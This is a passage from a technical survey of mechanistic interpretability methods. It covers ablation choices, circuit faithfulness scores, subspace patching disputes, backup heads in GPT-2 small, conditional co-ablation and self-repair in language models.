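The right replacement signal depends on the research question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the indirect object task as an example. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name should use zeros. Averages preserve the information that a name comes next, because it is the same in every sentence, so they suit a researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

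*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information that later components need, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a value from another sentence can make the model treat the input as that other sentence. It can also conflict with the outputs of the intact components, giving later components a combination that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much a component matters needs the effect of the deletion alone, but the experiment measures the two effects together.

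### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's answer is optimal ablation, which replaces the component's signal with the one constant that leaves the model's output closest to normal. For a component $A$ in a model $M$, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M_A(x,a)$ is the output on input $x$ when the component's signal is $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between two outputs. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average signal and improve it by gradient descent.

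No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Zeroing a component and replacing it with the best constant both remove all its information about the input, so if zeroing does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

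Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They also checked how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched sentences. Replacement signals from matched sentences give later layers relatively little misleading information, because the sentences share most of their words with the original.

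| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over matched sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched sentence | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. Matched sentences come close to the optimal constant, but someone has to construct them for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable match.

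The replacement method also affects the results for circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each method and measured how far their output distributions were from the full model's, using KL divergence. At 1,000 edges, circuits under optimal ablation had a divergence 32% lower than with matched sentences, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random sentences. However, the optimal ablation search adjusts the replacement constants together with the choice of edges. Although a constant can't carry information about a particular sentence, it can push every output towards what the task requires. The low divergence therefore reflects how well the remaining edges can perform with the most helpful constants, which may be better than they perform in the intact model.

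Noise has a different weakness, because it leaves part of the original signal in place. In causal tracing, a method for locating where a model recalls facts, the experimenter adds noise to the words naming a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restores one part of the network at a time. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant instead of noise, and recall appeared to depend on fewer layers. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, restoring any five attention layers recovered at most 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

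### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list for testing a circuit.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Layers, heads and feed-forward blocks, neurons or finer features |
| What to cut | Whole components, edges or complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, average, value from another input or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit leaves out |
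| Direction | Destroy the signal in the original run, or restore it in an altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The measure of success is a seventh choice. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found no two with the same set of choices.

A retest of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, gave scores that varied with the ablation method. Cutting edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores than deleting whole heads. Replacing activations with patched values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that belong to the circuit. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cuts edges at specific positions, had a median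 well above 100%. Scores also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. A good average can also hide large errors on individual prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

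A small artificial model shows that the same circuit can be perfect under one replacement and fail under another. Researchers compiled the model, a transformer, from a written program, so they know exactly how it works. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, which uses it only to get each character's position. Suppose the circuit leaves out this edge. If the experimenter replaces the edge's signal with its signal from another string, nothing changes, because positions are the same in every string. The circuit then counts as complete. If the experimenter sends zeros instead, the head loses the positions and the circuit no longer does the task.

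Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automated searches on the model, counting the edge as part of the true circuit, as it is under zero ablation. But the searches used patching, under which the edge is unnecessary, so they wrongly appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match patching and had all three searches score edges. Each search then recovered the circuit perfectly.

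The effect is also large in trained models. Pythia-2.8B can name the sport a famous athlete plays, and an earlier study had proposed a circuit for this. With patched values, the circuit's accuracy at choosing among three sports was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The patched values always came from a player of a different sport, so they favoured a wrong answer. With averages, accuracy was much higher. The 0% does not refute the earlier study, which was only meant to locate where the model recalls the sport.

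Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that the replacement also affects which circuit a search finds. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to complete a date with a later year and searched for circuits with EAP-IG. With averages as the replacement, the search returned 28 edges. With patched values it returned 16, and the overlap of 0.571 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) means that all 16 were among the 28. When they also combined edge scores across prompts by the median instead of the sum, it returned 10 edges, only three of them among the 28. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts, so similar disagreement rates don't show that two searches found the same mechanism.

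### Signals the network never produces by itself

A common objection to zeros and noise is that they put the network in a state no real input would produce, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. In the first table of this section, zeroing A sent the output to −5, although it is otherwise always 1 or −1. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) reject this objection in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, arguing that patched values keep traces of the original input, so only zeros fully remove a component's information. When they zeroed everything outside well-known circuits that researchers had found by patching, performance fell to near random. Wang and colleagues had reported noisy results from zeroing, but Yu and colleagues attribute such results to weak circuits rather than to zeroing itself.

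Their result shows that these circuits cannot work alone. But a circuit can fail this test either because it lacks information about the task or because its components lose the constant level of input they otherwise receive. The accuracy score does not distinguish between these causes. Li and Janson's comparison suggests that the second can have a large effect.

Patching can also produce unnatural signals, even though each patched value comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with signals that have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius $r$. One natural signal is $(r, 0)$ and another is $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from the centre. The paper proves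 that some patch of coordinates will produce an unnatural signal unless every combination of natural coordinates is itself natural.

In tests on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, three methods of changing a signal all produced signals further from the natural ones than natural signals are from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two kinds of input, rebuilding a signal from a learned dictionary of features, and patching a learned part of a signal.

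The distance alone does not show whether the experiment is misleading. Suppose the next layer multiplies the signal $h$ by a matrix $W$. If the patch adds a vector $v$ from the null space of $W$, meaning $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless for most claims about what the network computes.

A replacement signal becomes harmful when it activates a route that natural inputs don't activate. In one example, a network answers "A" when the sum of three hidden units is positive. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs of class B activate none of the three. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two class B signals, and both answers change to "A". One changes through the first unit, as it might with a natural input, and the other changes entirely through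 the third unit, which no natural input activates. Both results support the claim that adding the difference changes the answer, but the second is false evidence that the network normally recognises class A this way.

The harm can also appear only in some contexts. With the second patched signal, a larger version of the same network still outputs "A" when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but outputs a third answer, "C", when the context signal is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network never outputs "C" when the context signal is below 1.

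Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence by training the patch to stay close to the average natural signal with the intended properties. On an artificial task, this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with almost no change in accuracy. Patches with less divergence also worked better on classes absent from their training. But a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden route, and no general method yet distinguishes harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

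### Can a patch open a dormant route?

A dispute about this problem began with subspace patching, in which the experimenter replaces only part of a component's signal. For a direction $v$ of length 1, an original signal $a$ and a signal $a'$ from another input, the patched signal is

$$\tilde{a} = a + \big(v^{\top}a' - v^{\top}a\big)\,v.$$

Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching along it makes the model answer as it would for the other input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argue that patching along such a direction may create a route the model doesn't otherwise use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. Its output is twice the value of unit 2 plus the value of unit 3.

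| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 is connected to the output but is zero for every input. Patching along the sum of the two units adds half of the difference in unit 1 to unit 2, which changes the output.

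Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained a direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had not found to contribute much. When they patched only along this direction, using a sentence with the names in the other order, the logit difference fell by 46.7%. It rose by 8% when they patched the block's whole signal. The drop shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction in the null space of the block's output weights. They consider it implausible that nearly every block between communicating components naturally contains two signals that cancel out, though this one might.

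In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that natural signals vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a sound direction will usually lie partly in the null space. As an example, they apply the null-space test to unit 3 in the small network, a unit both sides accept as a real route. Removing the null-space part leaves the direction $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so unit 3 would fail the test.

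This calculation uses the remaining direction at its reduced length. The original test patches along the whole line through that direction, so it scales the direction back to length 1. The output is then 5, and unit 3 passes. But the sum of units 1 and 2 also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small network therefore supports neither side's view of the test.

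Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in GPT-2 small changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The patch also cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but they note that halving a tiny difference might not change any answers. The difference here is usually about 3.5, though, so the cut is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues also argue that a single component seldom changes an answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objections are stronger against a second experiment, on recalling facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the other fact's answer, and it would probably fail on new facts.

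In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address the dispute by comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole signal at each site (one region of the sentence at one layer). To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a signal add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the signal shifts the output in the opposite direction.

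In six small models, patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole signal at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect where whole-signal patching showed none, although half of these effects were less than 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Most of the excess over whole-signal patching disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole signal's effect, so the excess comes largely from a training goal that rewards bigger effects. Much of it also depends on changes in later attention patterns, since holding those patterns fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-signal effect.

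Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call such effects illusions. But if replacing the whole signal does not produce the same effect, the effect is weak evidence that the network normally depends on that site. This comparison can't identify the right direction. In the small network, the sum of units 1 and 2 has exactly the same effect as the whole signal, so it passes the comparison even though it uses a dormant unit.

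### What another group needs to know

To repeat one of these experiments, another group needs at least the following details:

- The original and altered inputs, how they are paired, and how many there are.
- The replacement value. For an average, this includes which inputs it covers and whether each position has its own. For noise, it includes the amplitude. For a learned constant or direction, it includes the training goal and the inputs held back for testing.
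- The units of the graph, whether the experimenter cuts components, edges or paths, and at which token positions. The report should also say which components recompute after the cut and whether the cut affects the circuit or everything outside it.
- The formula for the score, the order of averaging, and the spread across prompts, including the worst cases.
- How much the circuit changes with other replacements and other samples of inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Across their own models and tasks, the average was 0.561.
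- How far the patched signals lie from natural ones, outside the null space, and whether the result holds in other contexts, as Grant and colleagues advise. A random change of the same size is a useful comparison.
- For a learned direction, the effect of patching the whole signal at the same site, alone and together with another region of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

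## Removing several components at once to find backups

Most of the scores so far come from changing one component or connection at a time, so they can miss those that have backups. Biologists see the same problem in bacteria, which can survive losing a gene by using another pathway.

Suppose a network's output is $\min(3, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the signals from components A and B. If both signals are 3, the output is 3. Removing either component leaves it at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though restoring either one to a network that lacks both brings back the full output.

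### Interaction terms

The interaction term is the joint effect minus the separate effects. If $E$ is the loss of output from removing a set of components, then

$$I_{AB} = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

In the example, this is $3 - 0 - 0 = 3$. The table compares the example network with two others in which $a$ and $b$ are also 3.

| Output | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Gain from restoring one when both are missing | Interaction |
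|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(3, a+b)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Pairs with a positive interaction are called OR-like and pairs with a negative interaction AND-like, after the logic gates. In an AND-like pair, removing the second component has no further effect once the first is gone. When the interaction is zero, the effects of removing each component add up. The interaction equals the gain from restoring one component minus the loss from removing it, so an experimenter can find it by running both tests on a single component.

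Testing every pair is still not enough. If the output is $\min(3, a+b+c)$ and all three signals are 3, removing any two components changes nothing, and every pair has an interaction of zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. For a set $T$ of any size, the interaction is

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, E(A),$$

which counts only the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. The number of groups soon becomes unmanageable: the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

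The way an experimenter scores the output can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose three components each add 1 to a logit difference of 2.5. Removing one leaves the right answer ahead, while removing all three puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.5. The components look redundant to someone who counts wrong answers, although their effects on the logits add up exactly. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a result of this kind in models that read both images and text. Removing 21 heads together from Qwen-VL 7B changed its answer on a set of examples, and on 85.5% of these no single removal did. But single removals lowered the original answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so many small contributions can explain much of the result without any backup. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of examples that no single removal changed was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's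 effect.

The same caution applies to *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small transformers to sort numbers and studied components with large gradients but little effect on their own. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the separate results predict, but he compares it with the average loss from one component, and the sum of the separate losses would be larger. An answer also counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right, so the scoring may explain part of the larger drop.

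### Necessary and sufficient components

Removing a component tests whether the behaviour needs it while the rest of the network is working. Patching its original signal into a run on an altered input tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour while other components carry altered signals. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The reverse, noising, puts an altered signal into the original run and, like ablation, tests what breaks the behaviour. In the table above, removing one component misses the OR-like pair, and restoring one misses the AND-like pair.

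Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran both tests on every head of GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 indirect object sentences, each paired with a sentence containing unrelated names. The table gives some of their results in logits. (They define the interaction with the opposite sign.)

| Head | Role | Gain from restoring it alone | Loss from replacing it alone | Interaction |
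|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | 2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | 1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | −1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | −1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The name movers are OR-like. Head 9.6 looks harmful when it is the only head replaced, but restoring it gives the second-largest gain of any head. The heads that detect the repeated name are AND-like. Restoring one of them has almost no effect, probably because the altered sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers cannot copy "Mary" even if their attention is better directed.

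Across all heads, the two tests gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. When the altered sentence merely swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it:

$$|I| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

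Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's signal between the two sentences, $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypassing signals, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ measures how sharply the output curves as the residual stream changes. Both changes are small when the sentences are similar, and a linear network has no curvature, so its interactions are zero. But similar sentences can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, the breaking test ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although head 5.5 had come second with unrelated names.

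Most circuit searches use only the breaking test, so they can drop redundant edges. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran three existing searches with the breaking test and again with the restoring test. They labelled an edge AND if only the breaking test found it, OR if only the restoring test did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two edges leading to the same component in GPT-2 small. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more. Removing one OR edge did little, but this is partly true by definition, since OR edges are those the breaking test misses.

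The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, whereas the AND edges came from heads with different roles. Combining the two search directions also gave circuits whose removal damaged the model more than removing other circuits with the same number of edges. The labels are reliable only if both searches return circuits of about the same size; otherwise, some additive edges are mislabeled.

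### When patching and ablation disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the effect of patching a component puts no limit on the effect of removing it, or the reverse. The proof concerns a simplified network that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x).$$

Component $i$ sends a signal of strength $\alpha_i(x)$, and $\beta_i$ is the fixed weight of that signal in the score. Patching the component's signal from input $x_A$ into a run on input $x_B$ changes the score by

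$$\beta_i\,\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big),$$

while removing the component changes it by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$. The effect of patching depends on how much the signal differs between the inputs, and the effect of removal depends on its level on $x_B$ alone.

Suppose there are two components with $\beta = 1$, and $s_0 = 0$. Each sends −0.5 on $x_B$, for a total score of −1, and 1 on $x_A$, for a total score of 2. Patching either component's $x_A$ value into the run on $x_B$ raises the score from −1 to 0.5 and changes the answer. Removing either raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Conversely, if a component sends 5 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but removing it changes the score by 5.

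The effects of the components in this network are additive, so their interactions are zero and no component compensates when another is removed. A patch that changes the answer where an ablation does not is therefore weak evidence of a backup. The experimenter has to remove components together to show that a backup exists.

The theorem holds exactly only for this simplified network. In a transformer, removing a head changes what the feed-forward block in the same layer computes, even though the block itself is unchanged. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of small transformers trained on an artificial task. The simplified model's predictions were worse when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

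### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model is in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then found the circuit's eight backup heads by repeating path patching on the model without those three heads and picking the heads with the largest direct effects on the output.

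In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues repeated the removal with zeros instead of averages, starting from a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven separate losses. For random sets of the same size, the combined loss is roughly the sum of the separate losses. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains and the model still picks the right name in 71% of sentences, so other components must also support the behaviour.

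The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference support the same conclusion. The name movers had contributed 2.52. Removing them raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups account for only about half of the total increase.

Some of the documented backups barely change when the name movers are removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each backup's total effect with and without the name movers. The effect changed by less than 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. One likely reason the heads differ is that Wang and colleagues selected them by the size of their direct effect after the removal, so a head that was already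 active could qualify without changing.

Removing components together can reverse the apparent role of a large group. In the same study, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

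### How conditional co-ablation works

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they had already worked out what the name movers do and removed them as a group. Conditional co-ablation makes this into a general procedure. The analyst names a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head $u$ by how much its effect grows once $S$ has gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_u\big).$$

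Here $z$ is the logits of the intact model, and subscripts show which heads were removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, and averages this over the prompts. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It ignores shifts that raise every logit equally, because they leave the probabilities unchanged.

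A dormant backup has little effect while $S$ is present and a large effect after $S$ is removed, so it gets a high score. An irrelevant head has no effect in either state and scores zero. The method subtracts the effect in the intact model so that a head that matters equally in both states also scores zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to identify from separate measurements of each head in the intact network. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let a backup send the signal $b = 1$. The network adds

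$$\big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

to its logits, where $w$ is a fixed vector. While $q = 1$, the backup's signal is multiplied by zero. Removing it changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to it is also zero. A useless head that sends 1 to nothing has the same activity, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Any score computed from these three measurements must therefore treat the two heads alike. After the removal of $S$, the backup supplies all of $w$, and only then does removing it change the output.

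The proof covers only those three measurements and only a perfectly dormant backup. It leaves open whether the weights, or a head's relation to other heads, could reveal the backup.

A second result connects the score to the interaction terms. The growth in a head's effect on the logits is exactly

$$(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - (z - z_u) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup u},$$

the sum of every interaction between $u$ and some part of the primary set. In the network with output $\min(3, a+b+c)$, all the pairwise interactions are zero, but removing A and B together reveals that C is worth 3. The experimenter gets the whole sum without computing its terms, though terms with opposite signs can cancel.

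Each candidate needs two measurements, one with $S$ present and one without, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For GPT-2 small, with 141 candidates and three primary heads, this takes 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567.

### Finding the documented backups

The main test used 96 prompts from the indirect object task and was repeated with four different samples. It treated the eight documented backup heads as the right answers. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5.

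| Ranking by | State of the network | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in the gradient score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the direct effect on the two names | Both | 0.971 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
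| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient method does almost as well when it makes the same comparison. The last two rows show that someone who knows what the name movers do can recognise these particular backups in the intact network. Because only eight of the 141 heads count as correct, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank many wrong heads near the top. Four of this method's top eight heads are documented backups.

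The choice of primary set matters far more than how much damage removing it does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in effect on the task, effect on the whole output and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score fell to 0.40. The method still scored 0.909 among heads in the last three layers alone, so the result doesn't depend on a preference for late layers, where all eight backups lie.

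The documented labels are not fully independent of the method, because they also came from removing the name movers. The researchers therefore used only measurements of the intact network to build a second list, made up of five weak heads that attend to and copy names. Three of the five are documented backups, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list.

### From a ranking to a more complete circuit

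Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads keep the behaviour going by removing the name movers and holding the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these eight could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

They also tested whether adding the eight heads makes a circuit more complete. They measured incompleteness by comparing how much the logit difference drops in the full model and in the circuit when the name movers are removed, and taking the gap between the two drops. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50 and the documented circuit scored 0.30. Choosing heads just by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking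 is much worse at finding the backups, so a circuit can match the model's response without containing the right heads.

Another check removed the name movers along with either the selected heads or the documented backups. The two resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. With random heads instead of the selected ones, the gap was 1.24, so the selected heads reproduced the documented result only somewhat better than chance.

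No other model has a documented list of backups, so for eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and measured how well each model continued a repeated sequence without them. Removing ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random ones. However, heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than those chosen by conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and the best gradient method was slightly ahead on average (6.86 against 6.70). The damage shows that the selected heads matter, but not that they are backups.

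Another test compared the scores with each head's measured share of the repair, across four kinds of primary set and three sentence patterns. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations but averaged only 0.12.

The main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set, because the method cannot find it. With only one of the three name movers in the set, the ROC-AUC was still 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to the full set did more harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four, so an analyst who is unsure about a head is probably better off leaving it out.

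## Measuring how the rest of the network responds to a cut

Removing several heads together can show that some of them take over from others, but not how much of the damage they undo or what they were doing before the cut. Suppose a head raises the right answer's logit by 2, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.6. The rest of the network has made up the other 1.4, which is called self-repair. One explanation is recruitment, in which spare components become active when the main one fails. Another is release, in which components that were already offsetting part of the main one's effect have less to offset once it is gone. In both cases, the response happens within a single run of the model and the weights stay the same, unlike in recovery through further training. The response is not a feedback loop, because signals travel only forwards.

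### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts and compared every later layer's direct effect on the answer before and after the replacement.

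When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late feed-forward blocks, which lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the cut.

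For cuts in the middle layers, the attention and feed-forward responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied most of the response to early cuts, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the feed-forward blocks. The data therefore showed signs from the start of both recruitment and release.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

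### Normalisation and erasing neurons

A year later, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

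If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of the effect came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head that strongly supports the answer often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Removing it then shortens the stream, the factor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains gets scaled up:

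$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, cutting the head changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, even though no other component has changed its output. On the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values to compute it.

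Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which partly cancel a head's contribution in the intact model and cancel less of it once the head is gone. In the last block of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the single most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

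### Varying the size of the signal

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, namely fixed links that are already active in the intact model. They point out that deleting the signal shows only how a component behaves with and without it, not whether the component responded gradually or switched on. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail, and the score was the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that they call the core. Setting the core neurons to their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the score.

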